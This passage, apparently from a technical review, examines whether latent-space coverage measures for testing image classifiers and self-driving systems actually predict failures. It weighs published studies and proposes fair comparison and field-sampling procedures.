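LATTE also found more failures than CIT4DNN when a failure meant that two networks disagreed. With 10,000 tests each, LATTE and CIT4DNN found 2,756 and 718 failures for digits, 4,726 and 2,696 for clothes, and 4,991 and 2,463 for house numbers. This difference would be expected, because LATTE moves inputs towards other classes while CIT4DNN also tests ordinary inputs. A tester who wants to fill a particular gap may still prefer CIT4DNN.

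### How the settings affect the results

Vekariya and colleagues tested 84 configurations of a generator that alters photographs directly, for example by adding fog or blur. Each configuration combined one of seven coverage measures, one of three rules for choosing which image to alter next, and one of four datasets.

The choice of measure greatly affected running time but had little effect on the tests' final coverage. On photographs from 100 classes, a search guided by class dispersion covered 79.8% of DeepGauge's neuron sections, compared with 75.8% for a search guided by the sections themselves.

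The rule for choosing images mattered much more. With a rule from TensorFuzz that favours recently altered images, on average only 7% of the starting images led to a failure. This rose to 65% with a rule that makes an image less likely to be chosen each time the program uses it. Vekariya and colleagues raised it to 78% by limiting how often the program could alter versions of the same starting image.

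The choice of rule affected how useful the failures were for retraining. Retraining the 100-class network on failures found with the TensorFuzz rule lowered its accuracy on the original test set by 42.8 percentage points, apparently because repeatedly altering a few images had produced many near-copies of the same problem. Retraining on failures found with the paper's own rule raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

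Generated failures can also cover less than the tests they were generated from. On images of house numbers, the original test set had 85.9% distance-based surprise coverage, while the sets of generated failures reached only 47.9% to 60.9%. This is probably because misclassified images rarely have low surprise scores, which would leave the lower buckets empty. A team should therefore keep its original tests when it adds generated ones.

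### How generated tests mislead

A decoder can produce unrealistic images, such as one in which a road sign merges with its background. If the network misreads that sign, the tester learns little about how it will perform on the road. Speth and colleagues saw more failures when they drew starting vectors from further out, but they note that such vectors can decode into unrealistic images. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are better, because it can result from less realistic images.

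Moving an input through latent space can also change its correct label. Moving a 30 km/h sign towards an 80 km/h sign may turn the 3 into an 8. A network that then outputs 80 is right, but a program that still checks for 30 records a failure. In a study by Merabishvili and colleagues, people rejected 14 of the 25 digits generated without truncation, although all 25 had passed automatic checks. Conditioning a VAE on the digit 3 doesn't guarantee a legible 3 either.

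Even on a realistic image, a changed or disputed answer isn't always wrong. The paper on LATTE treats a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. Some images near a boundary have no single correct answer, because people disagree about them too. When two networks disagree on a clear image, at least one is wrong, but it may not be the one under test. If both make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

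### Checking generated tests by hand

Automatic filters can remove the worst images, but people need to check a sample of the rest. Merabishvili and colleagues used two assessors, who saw each image and its intended class but not how it was made or what the classifier had answered. They answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of the class, and settled disagreements by discussion. Showing the intended class may encourage people to say yes, so it is safer to ask them what they see. A team could use this procedure:

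1. Encode every generated image again and record the cell in which it lands.
2. Draw random samples of the apparent failures and of the tests that passed, with separate samples for common and rare regions. Mix in some real images.
3. Ask two people to judge each image independently, without seeing its intended class, its origin or the network's answer. They should say whether it could occur in use and what the correct answer is, with "can't tell" as an option.
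4. Let them discuss disagreements, and set aside any image on which they still disagree.
5. Count a failure only if the image is valid and the network's answer differs from the agreed one.

The passed tests matter because a changed label can hide a failure as well as create a false one. The real images show how strict the reviewers are. If they reject 10% of real images, a similar rejection rate for generated images is no cause for concern.

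Suppose a generator reports 2,000 failures and reviewers confirm 120 of a random sample of 200. The best estimate is that 60% of the reported failures, or 1,200, are real, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The team should report this estimate instead of the 2,000.

Reviewing a sample of the new tests isn't enough to show that a particular cell is covered, since the only tests in that cell may be invalid ones that nobody reviewed. Reviewers should confirm that each important newly filled cell contains at least one valid test. If the cell represents a dangerous condition, such as heavy rain at night, the team should also try to reproduce the test with a real photograph.

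## Checking whether coverage tracks failures before release

Filling gaps in a test suite takes time and money. The effort is easiest to justify if suites with higher coverage are better at exposing problems, which could mean any of three things:

- They contain more failures.
- They reveal more distinct faults.
- They detect more deliberately damaged copies of the network, which gives them a higher mutation score.

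Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Suppose suites A and B each contain 200 photographs of traffic signs. Suite A produces 30 failures, all on signs at night. Suite B produces 12, with four at night, four in glare and four on signs partly hidden by branches. B produces fewer failures but reveals three faults instead of one. Neither the failure count nor the fault count determines the mutation score. A suite without stop signs may miss a damaged copy of the model that can no longer recognise them, however many failures the suite produces.

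### How suite size creates a correlation

Larger suites usually have higher coverage and more failures, even if coverage has nothing to do with failures. Take a latent space with 100 cells that are all equally likely to receive an image, and a network that fails on 10% of the images in every cell. A random suite of $n$ tests reaches an average share of $1-0.99^n$ of the cells:

| Number of tests | Average coverage | Average failures | Failure rate |
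|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 10 | 10% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 20 | 10% |
| 400 | 98.2% | 40 | 10% |

Coverage and failures rise together in the table only because the suites get larger. Comparing suites of equal size removes the correlation, as it should in this example. Random suites of 200 tests contain 20 failures on average, whether they reach 83 cells or 90.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a real classifier. A suite of 5,000 photographs covered 58.53% of DeepGauge's neuron sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it more, to 64.50%. Earlier researchers had treated increases from adversarial images as evidence that coverage responds to errors.

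### Early results for neuron coverage

Chen and colleagues then tested the claim about failures by comparing test suites of equal size. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including some for speech recognition and driving. For each combination, attack method and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 tests), they built 500 suites that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. Neuron coverage and four measures from DeepGauge generally had no more than a weak positive correlation with the share of errors.

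Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with a moderate to very strong correlation in more than half of the nine combinations. This was the most encouraging early result for a latent measure, but it may depend on the adversarial inputs. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, the same study found no strong correlation when the suites contained only natural inputs. As a possible explanation, they cite other researchers' argument that adversarial inputs occur throughout the regions that coverage measures count, while natural failures are sparse and therefore harder to find using coverage.

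In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase neuron coverage. They modified two standard attack algorithms by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons, and produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks. They measured defects by how often the attacks succeeded, so this study also concerns the number of failures. Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher neuron coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results.

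Some of the negative results are unsurprising, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues say their results show that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, not that it is useless. The results also can't establish whether latent-space coverage tracks failures, since it considers combinations of neurons.

### Do suites with higher latent coverage contain more failures?

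The best evidence on Manifold Combination Coverage, a VAE-based measure, comes from experiments in which Byun and colleagues selected up to 10,000 images from a large pool. The experiments used small colour photographs as well as the digits and roads described earlier. On the photographs, tests selected for this measure did about as well as random tests.

The same experiments included a simpler method, which selects the images about which the tested network is least certain. For a classifier that gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$, uncertainty is

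$$-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an uncertainty of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. For the road networks, which predict angles, Byun and colleagues instead measured how much the prediction varied when they randomly switched off neurons. The table shows the share of tests that revealed failures, with three networks for each kind of image:

| Images | Random | VAE coverage | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and VAE coverage |
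|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% | 20–29% |
| Small photographs | about 11% | 11–12% | 25–43% | 21–40% |
| Roads | 16–17% | 31–65% | 56–78% | 31–69% |

The random figure for photographs leaves out one network, for which the paper gives 1.1%, probably a misprint for 11%.

On all nine networks, uncertainty alone found more failures than uncertainty combined with any of the coverage measures. A tester who only wants as many failures as possible should therefore sort the images by uncertainty. But many of those failures may be near-copies of one another, and avoiding near-copies is one of the main reasons to use coverage.

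The comparison may be unfair to the coverage measures. A suite stopped growing when no remaining image could increase its coverage, and some suites stopped before reaching 10,000 images. Byun and colleagues report failure rates as low as 0.1% for neuron coverage, far below random selection. Rates this low make most sense if they divided the failures by the limit of 10,000 rather than by the number of images selected. This could also partly explain the VAE's poor result on digits. Their graphs of failures against suite size support this reading, because most of the coverage measures yielded more failures than random selection while their suites were still growing.

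The evidence for Input Distribution Coverage looks much stronger, but it concerns the number of failures, not the number of distinct causes. Dola and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a fault. They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and faults for networks that classify digits, clothes and small photographs, and a correlation of 1 on ImageNet.

The way they built the suites also makes a correlation near 1 almost inevitable. They divided each latent coordinate into 20 intervals. The first suite contained every test image in interval 1, the second added every image in interval 2, and so on up to the whole test set. Each suite contains all the earlier ones, so coverage and the number of failures can't fall from one suite to the next. The number of tests in each suite would also have a correlation of about 1 with the number of failures, even though it doesn't measure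 what the tests contain.

The experiment does show that failures are spread widely over the latent space. If they had all been in the first few intervals, the number of failures would have stopped rising while coverage kept increasing, but Dola and colleagues saw no such plateau. This is a reason to test every region, but it doesn't show that one suite of 1,000 images will find more failures than another because its coverage is higher.

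Coverage can also be measured over whole scenarios used to test self-driving systems, where a simulated crash is a clearer failure than a disputed image label. Guo and colleagues list one set of such measures, Test Suite Instance Space Adequacy (TISA), among the black-box measures. TISA builds its space from features of the scenario, such as the shape of the road, and not from a network's latent vectors. Two scenarios with the same road and traffic could therefore share a position in this space even if the car's camera network represents them very differently. A correlation between TISA and crashes would be evidence for testing with varied scenarios, but not for latent-space coverage in particular.

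### Estimating distinct faults

Nobody can count a network's faults by reading its code, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate them by grouping similar failures:

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect those it misclassifies.
2. Compute 512 numbers for each image with VGG-16, and add the correct class and the predicted class.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP.
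4. Find dense clusters with another algorithm, HDBSCAN, and count each cluster as one fault. Ignore images outside the clusters.

A cluster might contain images of white cats on pale sofas that the network misclassifies as dogs. A test suite reveals this fault if it includes at least one of these images, and including fifty still counts as revealing one fault.

To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested them on the other 15% and on images from other clusters. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the first network correctly classified an average of 66.6% of the remaining images in the cluster and 27.7% of those in other clusters. The figures for the second network were 69.0% and 29.8%.

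This supports the idea that images in one cluster fail for related reasons, but it doesn't prove that they share a single cause, because retraining on some images would probably help with similar images anyway. The check also covered only the ten largest clusters for each network, and ignoring images outside the clusters may leave out rare faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then compared geometric diversity with the number of faults, using random suites of equal size. They drew 60 suites at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of dataset and network, which makes 30 comparisons:

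| Measure | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| DeepGauge's neuron sections | 5 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 of 30 |

The difference is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. With 60 suites, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be significant. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 for geometric diversity in four of the six combinations, so many were only just significant. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had correlations of 0.12 to 0.32 on one digit classifier, some above the threshold and some below it. Geometric diversity was more consistent, but even at a correlation of 0.39 it explains only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of the suites.

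In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. Geometric diversity gave some support to the claim about distinct faults, but neither measure supported the claim about failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the share of misclassified images is misleading because many images are misclassified for the same reason. That is sensible, but it makes their positive result depend entirely on how they count faults.

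The method may also be circular, because VGG-16 provides the latent vectors for both diversity and clustering. Failures far apart in its latent space increase the diversity score and also tend to fall into different clusters. If VGG-16 separates images by background, a test suite with many backgrounds could seem to reveal many faults even if the tested network ignores the background.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the entire test set, including correctly classified images, and checked whether suites that reached more of these clusters also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation, with values from −0.27 to 0.17 in eight comparisons, and concluded that their main result was sound. But this check uses the number of clusters, not geometric diversity, and it relies on the same VGG-16 vectors. Clustering the failures with a different encoder would be a better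 check.

This check also provides evidence against indirect coverage. The share of clusters that a suite reaches is a simple form of coverage in VGG-16's latent space. At equal suite sizes, this share did not track the estimated number of faults, even though the same encoder produced both sets of clusters.

*DeepGD* (2023) uses geometric diversity and the network's uncertainty to choose which images to label, and reports that these images reveal more faults than those chosen by nine other methods. But it estimates faults with the same clustering approach, so it isn't independent evidence. The uncertainty scores may also account for much of the improvement.

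Researchers can also look for distinct faults by retraining the network instead of using clusters. If a suite reveals more of the gaps in a network's training, adding its images to the training data should improve the network more. Byun and colleagues retrained six image classifiers with suites of 1,000 images. Leaving aside uncertainty-based selection, each classifier's accuracy after retraining differed by at most 0.8 percentage points across the selection methods, including random selection. One classifier reached 93.7% with every method. These results give little reason to think that coverage finds more useful failures, although the differences may have been too small to detect.

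### Detecting damaged networks

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* tests a claim about mutation scores. The paper's experiments used 129 damaged copies of three classifiers, each retrained with one of 15 kinds of mistake, such as wrong labels, missing training images or an unsuitable learning rate. For a damaged copy $m'$ of the original network $m$, the mutation score is the share of tests on which their answers differ:

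$$\mathrm{MS}_{m'}=\frac{|\{t\in T: m(t)\neq m'(t)\}|}{|T|}.$$

The correlations with this score were:

| Measure | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class dispersion | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | −0.94 | −0.93 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

The correlations don't support the paper's conclusion that class dispersion could replace resource-intensive mutation testing as a way to judge test data, because each data point is a damaged network, not a test suite. They show that dispersion is higher in more badly damaged networks, but not that a suite with higher dispersion detects more damage than one with lower dispersion.

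If the original network classifies 98% of the tests correctly and a damaged copy only 60%, the two must disagree on at least 38% of the tests. A large loss of accuracy therefore guarantees a high mutation score. Dispersion usually rises too, because it partly reflects the number of errors. Accuracy needs the same labels as dispersion and correlated more strongly with the mutation score on all three datasets.

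Testing the claim about suites would require keeping the damaged networks fixed and varying the tests. The comparison that Dola and colleagues made, described earlier, comes closer to this. A suite of left-tilted digits detected every damaged network while covering far fewer latent combinations than the full test set, so a suite can have a perfect mutation score without high coverage.

The other evidence for class dispersion is that the paper's fuzzed images had much higher dispersion than the original tests. But the program selected these images because they were misclassified, and accuracy on them was at most 10%, compared with at least 92% on the original tests. Their higher dispersion therefore doesn't show that the measure provides any information beyond the errors themselves.

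*Latent Space Class Dispersion* addresses the objection that the images might be unrecognisable noise. An automatic check accepted 99.56% of them as valid, but the check was lenient because its limit was meant to reject only 1 in 10,000 ordinary images. The selection problem would remain even if all the images were perfectly realistic.

### Does a more diverse suite have higher coverage?

To evaluate their measure, NLC, Yuan and colleagues ranked several test suites by supposed quality and checked which coverage measures gave the same ranking. They expected a good measure to give the highest coverage to 10,000 original photographs, less to 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs, and the least to 10,000 such copies, because they assumed that the suites' diversity decreased in that order.

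The 2026 review by Kim and colleagues rejects this assumption. A diverse suite of unusual images can still have low coverage because it leaves out most ordinary inputs. For example, eight tests spread around the edge of a 100-cell grid may lie far apart but cover only 8% of it. Fifty tests in neighbouring cells are less spread out but cover 50%.

Diversity also depends on how the tester measures it. Two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different neuron outputs. To show this, the reviewers chose 100 varied photographs from a test set, made noisy copies of them, and compared the distribution of the copies' neuron outputs with that of the full test set. The difference was 0.00008, where 0 means identical. When they chose all 100 photographs from a single cluster, the difference was 0.0114, about 140 times as large. Noisy copies of a few well-chosen photographs can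 therefore preserve much of the variety in the test set's neuron outputs.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues provide separate evidence that diversity differs from coverage. In 175 comparisons between geometric diversity and seven coverage measures, using test suites of equal size, they found only 13 significant positive correlations. Their coverage measures all came from the tested network, so the result may not apply to coverage in VGG-16's latent space.

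Yuan and colleagues also assumed that suites with more failures should have higher coverage. They expected coverage to be highest for sets of successful adversarial images, lower for the original test set, and lowest for 1,000 images whose adversarial changes had not altered the network's answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a suite of only difficult cases may produce many failures but cover little of the space, while a broad suite may cover most of it without any failures.

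The reviewers also question whether the 1,000 altered images should rank last. The changes move images closer to the network's decision boundaries, where a later version of the network might start to fail. The reviewers made 101 damaged copies of a network and found that the original tests detected 44 of them, while tests altered in this way detected 46. The difference is small, and the reviewers altered the original test set instead of using only 1,000 images. The result shows that such tests can be useful, but not that they are better than the original ones.

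Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how they respond to real or artificial faults, and note that the field has no comprehensive collection of real ones. They also suggest comparing suites that each contain the previous one, since the larger suite can't be weaker. This is a good way to check whether a measure responds to added tests, but it can't show whether coverage predicts failures better than the number of tests does, because the suites also differ in size.

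### Running a fair comparison

A team can test all three claims on its own network if it has a large pool of labelled images. To keep suite size and circular definitions from affecting the result, it could use the following procedure:

1. Draw several hundred suites of equal size, each with the same number of images per class.
2. Calculate the coverage of each suite, with all settings fixed in advance.
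3. Count its failures, then estimate its distinct faults by clustering the failures with an encoder that plays no part in the coverage measure.
4. Train a fixed set of damaged networks and count how many each suite detects.
5. Calculate the correlation of coverage with each of the three results, and compare it with the correlation for a simple alternative such as average uncertainty.
6. Repeat the procedure with other suite sizes.

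Using more suites makes weak correlations easier to detect. With 500 suites, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant, compared with 0.25 for 60 suites. A correlation of 0.09 is far too weak to help anyone choose between two suites, so the team should consider the size of the correlation as well as its significance.

Random suites of equal size also tend to have similar coverage. In the example with 100 cells, about 95% of random suites of 200 tests reach between 81 and 92 cells. To study a wider range of coverage, the team can build some suites with low coverage and some with high coverage. It should then check that the two groups contain similar proportions of difficult images, such as signs at night. If the suites with high coverage contain more night images, they may find more failures for that reason alone.

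## Checking whether coverage predicts failures in operation

Comparing test suites before release only uses images that the team already has. Failures in operation depend on the images that the network meets later, and coverage could predict them in two ways:

- Systems tested with higher coverage might fail less often in use than systems tested with lower coverage.
- One system's failures might gather in the regions that its tests missed.

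Systems tested with higher coverage could fail less often even if their failures were spread evenly over the latent space, because a company that aims for high coverage may also collect more training data. Failures could also gather in untested regions even if higher coverage didn't reduce them, since testing those regions won't make a system safer unless the developers fix the faults the tests find.

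None of the studies below establishes either claim. The closest evidence comes from road tests, recorded driving and simulation, and all of it concerns self-driving cars.

### When untested cells matter

In the traffic-sign example, 8% of the signs in use fall in cells that the tests missed. Suppose the network misreads 10% of the signs in those cells and 0.5% of the signs elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then

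$$0.08\times 0.10+0.92\times 0.005=0.0126,$$

or 1.26%. The untested cells contribute 0.8 of those 1.26 percentage points, so about 63% of all failures come from 8% of the signs.

If the network misreads 0.5% of signs everywhere, only 8% of its failures come from untested cells. A list of those cells would then predict failures no better than a random 8% of the signs. The result depends on the failure rate in the untested cells, since the rate elsewhere is 0.5% in every row:

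| Failure rate in untested cells | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from untested cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.47% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.62% | 26% |
| 10% | 1.26% | 63% |

More generally, let $u$ be the share of use in untested cells, and let $r$ be the failure rate there divided by the rate elsewhere. The share of failures from untested cells is

$$\frac{ur}{ur+(1-u)}.$$

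With $u=0.08$, untested cells produce half of all failures only if their failure rate is 11.5 times the rate elsewhere.

Coverage therefore predicts where failures will occur only if untested regions fail more often, which depends on why nobody tested them. If the tests lack glare because the team's cameras rarely recorded it, the training data probably lack it too, and the network may well do badly on it. If the tester skipped some cells because the network handled similar images well, the failure rate there may be lower than elsewhere, as in the top row of the table.

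Adding tests doesn't by itself change the failure rate. If the team adds photographs of signs in glare and does nothing else, the network still fails on 1.26% of signs. If it retrains the network and cuts the failure rate in glare from 10% to 0.5%, without changing the rate for other signs, the overall rate falls to 0.55%. A comparison between companies would therefore partly measure how well each one acts on its test results.

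### Recorded data from real roads

The closest evidence comes from road tests by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used about 177,000 recordings, of 10 to 15 seconds each, in which another road user cut in on the self-driving car. A separate model turned each recording into a latent vector of 64 numbers, based on the road layout and the movements of everyone involved. The researchers then grouped the vectors into 27 clusters.

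Predefined metrics automatically flagged events of interest in the recordings. The event rate varied considerably between clusters, with a standard deviation of 8.89 percentage points. This supports the idea that some regions of a latent space are much riskier than others, which must be true for coverage to predict failures.

Some of that difference may come from how the model works. Its input included the car's own speed and acceleration during the recording, so braking hard could change which cluster a car ended up in. The model was also trained to predict quantities such as the time to a possible collision from the latent vector. To predict failures, a tester would need to calculate the cell using only data from before the car reacted.

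Lu and colleagues also compared one month's events with a year of issues that human operators had reported and reviewed. Clusters with a large share of the events also tended to have a large share of the issues (rank correlation 0.84). But this could largely reflect how often each situation occurs. A cluster with 10% of the recordings will usually have more events and more issues than one with 1%, even if both have the same failure rate.

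The study doesn't report which clusters any earlier tests had reached, so it can't show whether problems were concentrated in the clusters those tests missed. The data also came from test drives, not customers' journeys.

Crash reports come closer to real use, but they leave out the trips without crashes, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a method that groups crash records into 20 clusters by type of situation and written account, then generates simulated tests from them. If one cluster has 30 crashes and another has 3, the situations in the larger cluster may be more dangerous, or they may account for ten times as much driving.

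Kim and colleagues provided evidence about direct measurement in a 2020 study of recorded images from Hyundai. They checked whether the network that labels road images did worse on more surprising ones. They scored the network on each type of object by dividing the area shared by its answer and the correct answer by the total area the two answers cover. If the answers share 60 pixels and cover 120 in total, the score is 0.5. A perfect answer scores 1.

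Across 2,186 test images, those with higher Mahalanobis surprise tended to have lower scores. The rank correlations were −0.46 for lanes, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.72 for the road surface. The most surprising images often contained complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. Kim and colleagues also calculated that if the company left the least surprising half of the images unlabelled, fewer than 5% of the skipped images would have scored below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings.

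This is good evidence that an industrial network does worse on inputs unlike its training data. But the training data may cover a region that the tests missed. A cell could contain 5,000 training images and no tests, and the network might do very well there. The images also came from data-collection vehicles during development, so the study doesn't show how the network performed after release.

### Recorded drives run again in simulation

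Companies also replay recorded drives in a simulator to see what a new version of their software would have done. In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024) did this at Zoox, a developer of self-driving taxis. They simulated 800,000 short scenarios from about 50,000 miles of driving and found 1,300 collisions, or roughly one in 615 scenarios.

Simulating every scenario takes a lot of compute, so they looked for ways to choose a smaller set. They trained a separate model on 14 million driving clips by hiding parts of each scene and having the model reconstruct them. The model represented each scenario as a latent vector of 64 numbers, and they used these vectors to group similar scenarios into clusters. They also trained a small network to predict from the model's output whether a scenario would end in a collision, and used its prediction as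 a difficulty score.

For a given number of simulations, choosing the scenarios with the highest difficulty scores found the most collisions, but this method selected none from 8% of the clusters. Those clusters contained only scenarios that the difficulty model rated as easier, so their collision rate was probably below average. If so, a tester who skipped them would have missed few collisions.

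Testing every cluster is still useful because the difficulty model was trained on collisions involving earlier software, and a new version might fail somewhere that used to be easy. Farid and colleagues therefore recommend a method that adds the difficulty score to each latent vector before clustering, then samples more often from the difficult clusters while still sampling from the easy ones. This method found fewer collisions than sampling by difficulty alone, but it represented all the clusters well.

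Sampling by cluster also lets the company estimate the total number of collisions. If a cluster contains 10,000 scenarios and 2 of the 500 that the company simulates end in a collision, the estimate for the whole cluster is 40. The company couldn't make this estimate if it simulated only the hardest scenarios, because it would have little evidence about the easier ones.

Farid and colleagues could have used Zoox's data to test the claim about untested regions, at least in simulation. Since they ran all 800,000 scenarios, they could have treated a small sample as the test suite and compared collision rates between the clusters it reached and those it missed. They report how many clusters the difficulty method missed, but not how many collisions those clusters contained. Some simulated collisions were false alarms, for example because the simulated car had moved away from its recorded path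 and the other road users didn't react.

### Predicting failures while the car is driving

Related research tries to predict a failure a few seconds before it happens. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. Like a VAE, the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds images. If it rebuilds a new camera image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and SelfOracle treats this as a warning.

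SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the errors on normal images, then sets the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms the developer accepts. In one example, the average error was about 0.038, and accepting false alarms on 1% of normal images gave a threshold of about 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the errors over several successive images so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

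The evaluation used only a driving simulator. Three driving networks drove on three tracks, in normal conditions and in combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog that were not in their training data. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance, and raised false alarms in 1% of normal driving periods.

False alarms were much more common in bad weather. With one driving network, a VAE as the autoencoder and the more sensitive of two settings, SelfOracle caught 149 of 196 failures but also raised 304 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its warnings were wrong. Unfamiliar images did not reliably predict failure, because the car often drove well in conditions it had never encountered.

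According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it uses no information from inside the driving network. Its autoencoder shares only training images with that network, so it might easily rebuild an image that the network misreads, just as a VAE can place a 30 sign and an 80 sign in the same cell.

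SelfOracle's success doesn't establish that latent-space coverage would work as well, because SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error and ignores where the latent vector falls. An image of heavy rain could have a large error and still land in a cell that contains dozens of tests. The evaluation also used conditions chosen because they were likely to cause failures, so the results don't show what share of failures in ordinary driving come from unfamiliar conditions.

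### Tests that exist only as requests

Comparing tested and untested regions requires knowing which regions the tests reached. This is not obvious in simulated tests, because a simulator may not produce what the tester asks for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) studied this problem in simulators that generate the scene as the car drives, so that other road users and the camera images respond to the car's actions.

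WM-Cov keeps three counts. Requested coverage includes every condition the tester asked for, realised coverage includes the conditions that occurred in the simulation, and valid coverage includes only those with plausible results that aren't duplicates. The conditions are named categories such as weather and type of encounter, but the same distinction applies to latent cells.

Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to one simulator, using two driving systems and six descriptions of conditions, such as rain at dusk or cyclists in fog at dawn. Of these, 304 produced complete runs and 56 only partial ones. Longer runs were less likely to finish. One driving system completed 84 of 90 five-second runs but only 58 of 90 runs lasting 7.5 seconds. A completed run doesn't prove that the requested conditions appeared, because the researchers didn't separately check how realistic the images were.

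Events that look dangerous can also be artefacts of the simulator. In a different simulator, Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events such as collisions and sudden braking, and classed 690 (57%) as artefacts. One possible cause is a map error that makes a road end abruptly and forces the car to stop.

They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events. Choosing for coverage alone gave 58 artefacts or invalid cases and only 17 valid failures. WM-Cov's own method gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage. But it had a large advantage, because its scoring formula penalises events the researchers had already marked as likely artefacts. The experiment shows how useful reliable labels are, but a team would have to produce those labels itself.

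Mistakes like these could make coverage look like a worse predictor than it is. If a tester requests heavy rain at night and the simulator produces a dry road, a program that counts requests will mark the rain cell as tested. When the network later fails in real rain, the failure will seem to come from a tested cell. The comparison should therefore use the cells where the simulated images landed, after someone has checked that the images are valid.

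### What companies can judge

Companies that run self-driving cars have some of the data needed to check whether systems tested with higher coverage fail less often, but outsiders can't do this without comparable figures from different companies. In *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. One said that developers rarely publish comparable results or explain how they obtained them.

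The interviewees could judge whether a system met requirements the team had set in advance. They also used success rates, scenario coverage, certification tests and mileage targets. One described releasing a system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Some relied partly on experience when the figures were inconclusive. Time and money also limited how much they tested.

The interviewees had no established method for deciding when their scenarios were comprehensive or realistic enough, and they had not found a generally accepted way to decide when a whole system is "safe enough". One interviewee described using structured safety arguments, which set out the evidence for each claim, but said the overall claim remained difficult to settle.

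Several practical problems would also affect a study of failures in use. Interviewees described incomplete vehicle logs, legal limits on moving data between countries, and occasional serious failures that nobody could reproduce. One said a network can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's computer.

Song and colleagues recommend using logs, driver interventions and failures from operation to extend later tests. This is sensible, but they haven't tried their proposed process on an industrial project. They also interviewed only nine people, seven of whom they found through existing contacts, so other companies may have better methods.

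### A study within one system

A company could find out whether its failures gather in untested regions without help from its competitors. For the traffic-sign classifier, it could use this procedure:

1. Before release, save the exact version of the network that will run in the cars, together with the separate encoder and the boundaries of all the cells. Record which cells contain valid tests, how many each contains and whether the network passed them.
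2. After release, collect a random sample of signs from normal use. Choose them without looking at the network's answers or at reports from drivers.
3. Have people label the signs without seeing the network's answers or the cells. Allow "can't tell" as an option.
4. Calculate the failure rates in tested and untested cells, with their margins of error.
5. Check how well direct coverage, indirect coverage and the network's confidence each predict the failures.

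Fixing everything in advance matters because there are many ways to divide a latent space. A team that tries 20 grids after seeing the failures will probably find one in which the untested cells seem especially prone to failure, even if coverage does not predict failures.

With the failure rates used above, 5,000 labelled signs would be plenty. About 400 would fall in untested cells, with around 40 failures, and 4,600 in tested cells, with around 23 failures. The estimated failure rates would be 10% and 0.5%, with 95% margins of error of about 3 and 0.2 percentage points.

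A smaller difference takes more labeled signs to detect. If the failure rate in untested cells is 1%, the 400 signs would contain about four failures, compared with two if the rate were 0.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the company labeled 4,000 signs from each group, it could expect about 40 failures at 1% and 20 at 0.5%, which would usually be enough to tell the rates apart. It must then weight the groups by their true shares, 8% and 92%, when it calculates the overall failure rate.

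The margins assume that the signs are independent. Fifty frames of the same sign from one passing car are closer to one observation than to fifty, so the company should use one image per encounter and spread the sample over many cars and days.

A measure that flags more signs will catch more failures by chance, so a fair comparison flags the same number of signs with each predictor. Suppose 8% of signs fall in untested cells under direct coverage and 15% under indirect coverage. The company could rank all the signs by their distance from the nearest test in each latent space and take the most distant 8% from each ranking. It could also take the 8% with the lowest confidence, then count the failures in all three groups.

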